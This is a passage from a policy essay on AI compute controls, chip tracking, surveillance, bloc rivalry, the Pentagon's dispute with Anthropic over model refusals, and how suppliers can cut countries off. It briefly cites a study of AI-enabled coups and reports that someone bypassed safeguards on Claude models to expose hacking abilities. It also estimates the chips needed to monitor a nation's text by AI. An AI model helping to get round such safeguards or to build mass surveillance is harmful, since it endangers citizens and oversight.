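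More efficient ways to prove compliance would help enforce rules about how much compute developers may use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report how much compute a developer used, what data it trained on and which techniques it applied, while protecting its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, concluded that existing hardware is already enough to verify some international agreements.

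Rules about uses are harder to verify. A machine can prove that a job used fewer than 10^25 operations, but not that a customer isn't planning an attack. A program inside a sealed environment could read a conversation and report only whether it looked dangerous, but it would make mistakes, and someone would have to open the suspicious conversations to find them. Privacy would also depend on who decided what the program looked for, because hardware that reports one bit about weapons could report one bit about criticism of the government. Dsj's doubt is therefore well founded for rules about uses, but less so for limits on the size of a training run.

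### A lead at the frontier, or a ban on a capability

Whether controls can stay limited to large firms depends on the controls' purpose. Egan estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months, so it falls nearly threefold a year. The table starts with a task that takes 10,000 AI chips today and compares a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed with a sixfold fall, which might happen if AI sped up AI research.

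| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 123 | 8 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 or 2 |

Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. At that price, the 10,000 chips cost $400 million, which only a large company or a state could afford. Forty-one chips cost about $1.6 million and, at the power draw that Sastry and colleagues estimate, need about 50 kilowatts, roughly as much as one fast charger for electric cars. If 41 chips take three months to do the job, ten could do it in about a year, provided the model fits on them.

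If the number of chips needed for a task falls by a factor of three each year, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would drop below the November 2026 rule's threshold of about 758 H100s in about two years and four months. If the number falls by a factor of six each year, this would take about 17 months.

More and more owners would then have enough chips. Suppose that 20 organisations own at least 10,000 chips each, and that each halving of this threshold doubles the number of owners who meet it. Both assumptions are invented, but they show the scale of the problem. After five years, inspectors would have to watch nearly 5,000 owners at the threefold rate and about 155,000 at the sixfold rate. Many in the second group would be small firms, laboratories and individuals.

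None of this happens if the aim is only to keep a rival behind the leader. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so building a frontier model takes more and more compute, even as matching an older model takes less. Sastry and colleagues expect a small number of actors to keep developing the most capable models as long as more compute keeps producing better ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly concludes that a fixed regulatory compute threshold will come to cover a large number of models unless regulators keep raising it.

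Alexander's best-known figure is Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If there are roughly 8 billion such devices, that means 400 to 800 million. He is surely right that not even the Chinese government could enlist so many in secret. Small chips also work badly together over long distances. By his account, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips.

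The number of devices needed to reach a fixed capability falls quickly. After five years, a model as capable as today's best would take between 1.6 and 3.3 million devices at the threefold rate, and between 50,000 and 100,000 at the sixfold rate, even if phones and computers got no faster. Linking them would still be difficult, but doing it secretly might become possible. The 5 to 10 percent figure is therefore a good reason not to regulate phones to protect a lead at the frontier, but it has little bearing on how to keep today's most dangerous abilities from everyone.

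Missing chips matter in the same way. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan aims to track 98.5 percent of AI chips and assumes about ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible. In a world with 10 million AI chips (another invented figure), 150,000 would escape tracking. These could carry out the 10,000-chip task 15 times today, and more than 3,600 times after five years at the threefold rate. A regime with this leakage can still preserve a lead, because its members keep far more compute than the cheats, but it can't prevent someone from developing a deadly capability that requires little compute.

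Plan A recognises part of the problem. According to Alexander, if consumer hardware production looked likely to double from its current level, governments might cap it with tradable permits or require new designs that can't train AI. He doesn't expect this before the mid-2030s unless AI causes an economic boom. Redesigned chips would spare people from being watched, but would restrict what they could do with their own computers. It is also unclear how well a chip could prevent AI training while still running demanding graphics, since both rely on similar arithmetic.

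Both growth rates could slow. People can also gain a capability without training a model, because once a developer has published a model's weights, others can use or modify it. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models with $200 and a single graphics processor, which inspections of large data centres would not have detected.

### Watch everyone, or prepare for the spread

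In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that wide surveillance may be necessary. This kind of argument applies to AI only if a small group could cause a catastrophe with a model of some fixed ability and defences could not keep up. If both were true, registering factories would no longer be enough once the model fitted on one or two chips, and the authorities would have to watch people.

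Enforcement would also have to cover nearly every owner. In the example with 155,000 owners, a system that covered 99 percent would miss about 1,550, any one of whom might be able to cause a catastrophe. The system would have to work in every country, including those whose governments would be willing to use it against their opponents. Bostrom's conclusion and dsj's fear therefore both describe a world under near-total surveillance. Bostrom and dsj disagree about whether a catastrophe or a permanent dictatorship is more likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk.

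Sastry and colleagues prefer to leave small-scale computing unregulated and prepare for the consequences. They argue that society should use the powerful computers it can govern to develop defences against threats from the weaker ones it can't. Compute controls would allow time for this work. How much time would depend on how fast the computing power needed for dangerous AI fell, and defences against some threats, such as engineered diseases, might not be ready before then.

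Their first guardrail is to exclude small-scale computing and chips not designed for AI from compute controls. They also want regulators to collect as little information as possible, and to use the controls only against harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. Regulators would review the thresholds at least once a year. They want the law to limit what regulators may ask for and whom they may regulate, and to provide for judicial review, protection for whistle-blowers and public reports.

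The exemption for small-scale computing protects individuals best, and it will come under the most pressure. If a government wants to stop the spread of a model that now needs only 41 chips, it will have to drop the exemption or give up. Legal limits could force the government to debate that choice in public, but they are much less effective where courts are weak or where the government can set them aside in a national emergency.

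### Tracked chips in other people's countries

These safeguards also mostly protect a country's own residents, while compute denial requires watching chips abroad. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, objects to such monitoring on grounds of sovereignty. It discusses a draft BIS rule that the press reported in March 2026 and the US government withdrew the same month. According to the paper, American officials might have claimed the right to enter foreign data centres, examine the servers and read operating logs. Applicants building medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose who rented their compute and the architecture of their models.

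Fudan's analysts make a similar complaint about the Chip Security Act, a pair of bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 that would require controlled chips to verify their location. If Washington made this a condition of small purchases, they warn, it could trace the servers of research institutes in Europe and Asia. A data centre on a country's own soil could become, in their word, a US "enclave". An operator that refused to disclose its customers could lose its chips, but disclosure could drive those customers away.

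The paper relies heavily on inferences from leaks about a rule that never took effect, and a Chinese university has reasons to present American controls unfavourably to other countries. But the November rule does require suppliers to obtain a data centre's customer checks, which is a milder version of what the paper describes. The disclosure also goes only one way, so American officials learn about data centres in Malaysia without having to tell Malaysian officials anything about those in Virginia.

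Location reports would not show Washington what people in Kuala Lumpur ask a chatbot, though operating logs might, depending on what they contain. A foreign government cannot easily confirm that a tracking chip reports only its location, and if Washington can also switch the chip off remotely, it has power over whatever runs on it. Buyers who dislike this will have a reason to choose Chinese chips once those are good enough. Washington would then be able to track fewer chips, however strict its rules for the rest.

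## Would rivalry between blocs make governments more authoritarian at home?

Limits on chip monitoring protect people only if the government doing the monitoring respects those limits. Rivalry between blocs might make governments less willing to respect them. The argument for this has four steps. First, a foreign threat gives leaders a reason for secrecy and emergency powers. Second, secrecy and high costs leave the most capable AI with a few companies and the executive branch. Third, AI takes over the work of soldiers, officials and analysts who might have refused an improper order. Fourth, the government keeps its emergency powers after the emergency ends.

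### The garrison state

The idea that rivalry between blocs makes governments more authoritarian is much older than AI. In "The Garrison State" (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell predicted rule by specialists in violence. The Cold War tested his prediction, since the United States faced a heavily armed rival for four decades. Aaron Friedberg argued in 2000 that American institutions had kept the country from becoming a garrison state.

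The Cold War expanded the American state. Washington built large permanent intelligence agencies, and in the early 1950s officials investigated the political loyalty of thousands of citizens. But elections continued, presidents left office when they lost, and courts ruled against the government. If Friedberg is right that institutions made the difference, rivalry is most dangerous in countries where institutions are already weak, or where AI lets a government work around them. The United States was also rich and an ocean away from its rival, though, so its example alone can't settle whether he is right.

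Taiwan and South Korea each faced a hostile neighbour, and their authoritarian governments used the threat to justify repression. Taiwan's kept martial law in force from 1949 to 1987. Both countries later became democracies while the neighbour was still hostile. An outside threat evidently doesn't make dictatorship inevitable, but it can help a government defend emergency rule for decades.

It is hard to generalize from such cases because causation can run in both directions. A repressive government may pick quarrels abroad, or exaggerate a threat to excuse what it already wanted to do. A convincing study would follow countries before and after a threat they had not provoked, and compare them with similar countries that faced none.

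### A temporary power that lasted fourteen years

The American telephone-records programme shows how an emergency power can outlast the emergency. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The programme started on the president's authority alone, but from 2006 a secret court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant because analysts might need to search them all to find a terrorist's contacts.

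The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of June 2015. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order for a specific search term to get them.

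American institutions corrected the abuse, as Friedberg's argument suggests they would, but they took about fourteen years and corrected it only partly. The government could still obtain call records in smaller quantities, and it kept other surveillance programmes.

The threat in this case was terrorism, so a government doesn't need a rival bloc to justify mass surveillance. The public debate began because one insider broke the rules to reveal the surveillance, and a programme run almost entirely by AI would have fewer people who could do that.

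### Fewer people who can refuse

Amodei's point that dictators need soldiers, police and officials can be expressed as a probability. Suppose an illegal operation needs n people, and each independently has a probability r of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − r)^n.

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses if 1 in 100 would | Chance that nobody refuses if 5 in 100 would |
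|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |

Real refusals are not independent. A ruler picks loyal people for sensitive work, and someone who sees a colleague refuse may find the courage to do the same. One refusal may also fail to stop anything. But the table shows why replacing 500 people with 20 could matter more than replacing average officials with loyal ones. At a 1 percent refusal rate, cutting the number from 500 to 20 raises the chance that nobody refuses from under 1 percent to more than 80 percent.

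"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) covers the extreme case, a seizure of power, including possible routes to one and safeguards against it. Even short of a coup, much depends on whether the AI would refuse illegal orders. Developers already train models to decline some requests, so in principle a system could refuse such an order more reliably than a frightened official. But a ruler who controls the training could remove those refusals, and a government that buys AI can choose a supplier whose model lacks them. A 2026 American court case centered on almost exactly this choice.

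### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

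In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI's surveillance powers in mind. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

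On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk and cut off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

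Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic might access Claude through a back door after deployment. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Its remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it couldn't trust the company. The judge accepted, however, that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

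In a second case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government. On September 25 it upheld a separate order that excludes Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, though a permanent injunction from California still blocks the wider ban. The outcomes differ partly because the cases involve different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system.

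The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the government excluded Anthropic only because the company refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy played no part. The California court saw in the same record an attempt to make an example of a critic. How far the dispute is evidence of authoritarian conduct depends largely on which court is right, since it is ordinary for a customer to walk away from a contract.

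On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

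### Refusal as a supply chain risk

In the D.C. Circuit case, the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. It made no difference to the majority that Anthropic meant no harm, though the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that a power associated with hostile suppliers may now be used against American companies whose restrictions hinder the military.

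Commanders have good reason to want software that won't stop in the middle of a battle, because a stoppage could kill the people relying on it and the model won't have all the information the commander has. But if the government may exclude a supplier because its model might refuse, AI that replaces officials won't necessarily be able to refuse orders as those officials could. The law would have to protect that ability or create another check in its place.

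Anthropic's position also faces a democratic objection. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president and a Congress but not the head of a software company, so someone who fears power in few hands should also be uneasy about a company's veto over military uses.

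Thayer's argument depends on whether Congress has already forbidden the kinds of surveillance that people should fear. If it has, Anthropic's restriction was redundant and dropping it would have harmed nobody. Amodei claims that the law has gaps. An agency that may lawfully hold a million people's records has so far lacked the staff to study each person, but with AI it can do so without breaking any rule. A law limiting such analysis would address both men's concerns, since elected representatives would have set the limit.

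Refusals by companies are a poor substitute for refusals by officials. When an order needs hundreds of officials, a few who refuse can obstruct it, but a government with several AI suppliers needs only one that agrees. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. If each of four companies had an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one would agree.

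The dispute gives only modest support to the idea that bloc rivalry causes such pressure. The two courts weighed two reasons, the reliability of military tools and trust in a supplier, that a government with no rival in AI could also have given. National security did make the courts more deferential. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI "during an active military conflict". In September, according to Steptoe, the majority held that courts should resolve legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. This deference is the first step of the mechanism, but the United States was not at war with China in April, so the wartime reasoning did not come from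 bloc rivalry.

### The race as a reason not to regulate

People who argue against regulating AI companies cite China far more openly. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls their argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He finds it in both governments and companies. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned in the same speech about authoritarian regimes using AI. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

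The argument has come close to changing the law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The ban did not become law. It would have removed a check that Friedberg's argument depends on, because the states can act when the federal government won't. Unless federal rules were strengthened, the ban would have reduced public control over AI companies.

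Abiri argues that the case for deregulation rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the lead makes the country safer overall.

Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. That figure predates 2026, and the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was clearly wider, although on a different index. A narrow gap also gives his opponents an argument, because a rule that delays American companies by half a year could then let Chinese companies overtake them. How much that would matter depends, as with compute denial, on whether being first brings a lasting advantage.

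Abiri says that clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where economists who reviewed the evidence found that effects on competitiveness were generally small. But environmental rules rarely forbid the product itself. Making a developer wait a year before releasing a model would cost it much more than requiring it to report incidents, so the effect on competitiveness depends on the rule.

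His third objection is that unregulated AI makes the country less safe even if it stays ahead. He expects a lack of safeguards to lead first to worse cyberattacks and disinformation, then to wider access to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. When one country drops its rules, it gives the other a reason to do the same, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

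Deregulation can occur alongside authoritarian rule, though the two differ. A garrison state would direct its companies closely, whereas under the Regulation Sacrifice the government leaves them alone. The Trump administration has resisted rules on how companies develop AI while demanding that they place no restrictions of their own on military use of it. Under that combination, neither legislators nor suppliers would limit what the executive does with AI beyond what older laws already forbid.

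### What the rivalry itself adds

Much of the authoritarianism people fear from AI could develop without rival blocs. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes five ways AI could strengthen authoritarians, none of which requires a foreign rival. AI companions and AI-generated content could weaken the groups through which citizens organise. Propaganda could distract or deceive people. Automation could shrink the middle class, surveillance could expose dissidents, and armed machines could suppress them.

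The essay's evidence that civil society matters comes from comparisons such as Tunisia and Egypt after the Arab Spring. Tunisia had an independent national labour union that pressed the new government to become democratic, whereas Egypt's rulers had long repressed or co-opted such groups. The two countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The essay's economic argument is an analogy with oil states, where the government has less need of its people's consent because its money comes from a resource that takes few workers to produce. AI could have a similar effect if it produced most of a country's wealth with little labour. But that wealth would go first to companies, and a government would have to tax or control them to become independent of its citizens.

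Its evidence on surveillance is more direct. American agencies already buy people's location data and use facial recognition software, which has helped identify protesters. AI makes such data easier to combine, with or without a rivalry with China.

Rivalry can still change how quickly governments do these things and how easily they justify them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that after Congress defeated much of President Biden's social programme, competition with China gave him a way to justify expensive industrial policy. On this account, rivalry helped a government do what it already wanted to do. Industrial subsidies are not repression, but a government could use the same justification to conceal a surveillance programme.

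| Development | What could cause it without rival blocs | What rivalry adds |
|---|---|---|
| More surveillance of citizens | Cheap analysis of existing data; fear of crime or terrorism | A justification for expanding it and keeping it secret |
| Frontier AI in few hands | The cost of training | Reasons to restrict access and to bring developers closer to the state |
| Fewer officials who can refuse | AI that is cheaper than staff | Pressure to automate the armed forces quickly |
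| Weak rules for developers | Lobbying; dislike of regulation | The warning that China will win |
| Emergency powers that stay | Any long emergency | A threat with no obvious end |

Rivalry may matter most in the last row. As an attack or war recedes into the past, people start to ask why the exceptional measures are still in place. A contest over AI has no agreed end point, and each new model from the other side can renew the alarm. But the Cold War was equally open-ended, and American democracy survived it.

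Rivalry is also distinct from compute denial, and so far the two have not risen and fallen together in US policy. Phenomenal World reports that in July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan under the slogan "Winning the Race" while allowing Nvidia to resume sales of a less advanced chip to China. In January 2026 the administration allowed sales of the stronger H200, and Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use" the same month. Pressure on Anthropic grew while chip controls loosened. A few months in one country can't show that denial has no effect on freedom at home, but they suggest that selling China more chips would not by itself make Washington more restrained in its own use of AI.

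## What happens to the denied country and to those that depend on a bloc?

Amodei opposes selling chips to China partly because the country already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Withholding chips would weaken that state only if repression needed the kind of computing power that export controls make scarce. Research on Chinese policing suggests that AI was already helping the authorities prevent protest years before the United States restricted any AI chips.

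### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They matched these by place and date with government purchasing records, which contained about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

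The economists compared each prefecture (a district within a province) with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes. Police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to test whether unrest itself led to purchases. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain or thunder helped determine whether a prefecture had unrest too. Unrest attributable to the weather was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also hurt local incomes and budgets, but the result held when the economists allowed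 for both.

Measuring the effect on later protest was harder, because the prefectures that buy the most facial recognition tend to be the most restless. The economists instead took weather that usually brings unrest and checked whether it did so less often where the police already had more of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the weather's effect by a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The result for those public bodies makes it less likely that the explanation is well-run places buying more technology and also having fewer protests.

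The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases prevent unrest. The second effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of the four versions of the main test. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes how people adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, while officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. Protests against the "zero covid" lockdowns broke out in November 2022 despite the surveillance, and the government soon abandoned the policy.

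A year after buying facial recognition, Chinese police departments hired fewer officers, and more of those they did hire worked at desks. This is a small example of AI reducing the number of people a government needs. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a technology company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and many were for commercial customers. China's security agencies thus give its AI industry money and data that American export controls can't take away.

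The purchasing records end in 2019, three years before the first chip controls, so they can't show how denial has affected Chinese policing since.

### How much compute mass monitoring needs

Facial recognition is an old use of AI. A government might now want a language model to read everything its citizens write and say, and a rough calculation shows what that would take.

Suppose each of 1.4 billion people produces 13,000 tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 10,000 English words. The total is 1.8 × 10^13 tokens a day. A model with 10 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) performs about 2 × 10^10 operations per token, so it would need 3.6 × 10^23 operations a day, or 4.2 × 10^18 a second. If an H100 achieves 40 percent of its rated 990 trillion operations a second in practice, the government needs

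4.2 × 10^18 ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 10,600 H100s.

The table shows how the answer changes with the ambition of the system.

| What the government does each day | Active parameters | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything with a small model, then the most suspicious 1 percent with a large one | 1 billion, then 100 billion | 2,100 |
| Reads everything once | 10 billion | 10,600 |
| Reads everything once with a large model | 100 billion | 106,000 |
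| Rereads each person's last 30 days | 10 billion | 319,000 |

China had about a fifth as much computing power in AI clusters as the United States in May 2025, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that a single American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, now has some 550,000 current chips. If the ratio still holds, that cluster alone implies that China has the equivalent of at least 110,000 such chips. Reading everything once would take less than a tenth of that number.

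Monitoring is also easier than frontier training on poor hardware. A training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a government can split messages among old, weak or scattered chips that never communicate. Denial severe enough to slow frontier training therefore may not prevent mass monitoring. The government of a smaller country, with ten million citizens, could read everything once with about 76 H100s, a tenth of the number at which the November 2026 rule starts to restrict a foreign data centre.

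The calculation assumes that the government already has everyone's words as text. It leaves out the compute for transcribing speech and analysing video, and the staff to act on the results. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 1.4 million innocent people to investigate daily.

Advocates of denial can reasonably reply that it can make more precise repression harder, even if it can't stop the crude kind. Better models would make fewer false accusations and understand more coded language, and with more chips a government could follow each person over weeks instead of judging single messages. The bottom two rows of the table need 10 and 30 times as much compute as reading everything once, and chips used for this would be unavailable for training or for paying customers.

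The expense may fall, though. Egan estimates that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls nearly threefold a year. At that rate, in about three years, rereading everyone's last 30 days would take no more chips than reading everything once takes now.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 1,636 deals for surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

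About half of China's deals were with mature democracies and half with autocracies and weak democracies, while American deals were mostly with mature democracies. Richer countries buy more technology of every kind, so the economists compared surveillance AI with China's other high-technology exports, such as robots. Relative to those exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The economists found no such difference for American exports.

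The timing of purchases suggests a political motive. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but they didn't buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States.

It is less certain that the technology made these countries more authoritarian. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the decline, and they found a similar though less certain decline among buyers of American systems. One of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. But if heavier buying made no difference, chance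 would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

Much of the data came from the companies' own announcements, and American firms may be less likely to announce sales to autocrats. Still, the pattern suggests that chip controls on China will do little to help people in the countries that buy its surveillance systems, since China was exporting these systems long before it had chips like the H100. If the United States also refuses AI to those countries, they will have another reason to buy from China.

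### How a supplier can cut a country off

A country that gets its AI from abroad can lose it at several points, and some losses hurt much sooner than others.

| What the country gets from abroad | How the supplier can stop it | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Refuse to license new ones | Installed chips, until they fail or become outdated |
| Cloud computing | Close the accounts | Only what the country can also run elsewhere |
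| Models it uses over the internet | Block its users or switch the model off | Other models |
| Open-weight models it has downloaded | Withhold later versions | Its own copy, if it has the chips to run it |

The fastest cut-off so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes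 that the order didn't require a general shutdown.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work. Buying through a large cloud company didn't help, because the order applied to the models' developer. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. Foreigners regained access to Fable on July 1, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

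Press reports suggest that officials issued the order because someone had bypassed the models' safeguards and exposed dangerous hacking abilities. American customers lost the models too, so the order was apparently not meant to pressure other countries. But it showed that Washington can withdraw a model from its allies within hours. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

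A supplier with this power can attach conditions to continued access. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, it might ask a country to limit technology cooperation with China, make security commitments or buy from approved companies. The United Arab Emirates has accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China in return for chips and a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. These terms concern loyalty to the bloc, not how the government treats its own people, so a friendly autocracy could meet them and still use the compute for surveillance.

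Companies can make demands as well. Segal warns that AI firms could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. But American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and every cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. China could use the same power by withholding its companies' future models.

### What the countries in between can do

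*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin School, 2025) describes a choice between "dependency" and "weakness" for middle powers, which are states with real economic or technical weight that don't lead in frontier AI. A middle power can adopt American or Chinese systems and risk stolen data, worse terms and sudden restrictions, or it can avoid those systems and fall behind economically and militarily.

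#### Align with one bloc

Chatham House, a London think tank, considers aligning with a leading power a reasonable choice for states with serious security threats or little technical capacity. They get advanced AI quickly without paying to develop it. The Emirates had a strong negotiating position because they could offer capital and energy. A country with less to offer would get worse terms, and any junior partner may have to adopt the leading power's standards and give up the other bloc's technology. Its access also depends on the leading power's continued goodwill, and the June order at first made no exception for allies.

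#### Hedge

A state can also buy from several suppliers and build its own systems only where it most needs independence. Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies but pays for Japanese-language models for government use. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keeping an open-weight model on domestic computers. It estimates that the computers for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion.

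The fallback would be useful but weaker. British and American government testers tried AI models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times in ten. A country defending itself with Kimi K3 could therefore face attackers with better tools. Kimi K3's developer also recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so a country that can't get chips can't use it properly.

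A country that hedges by combining American, Chinese and domestic systems needs skilled staff to make them work together, and both blocs may come to distrust it. If Washington restricted Chinese open-weight models and pressed its allies to do the same, the government that controls the allies' main supply could also take away their fallback.

#### Pool resources

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together, as European countries built Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. The partners would pool their computing power, specialised data and researchers, and focus on approaches that don't require the leaders' scale. They could also compete on reliability, since banks or hospitals may pay more for AI they can control and trust.

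The proposal understates how far behind the partners would start. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but some of them left for American companies and may not want to return. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2 has now, and European industry pays about twice as much for electricity. Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment.

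Pooling also leaves the partners dependent on imported chips. If a joint project came close to the frontier, Washington could refuse to license the next generation of hardware. The partners would need leverage to prevent that.

#### Trade support for guaranteed access

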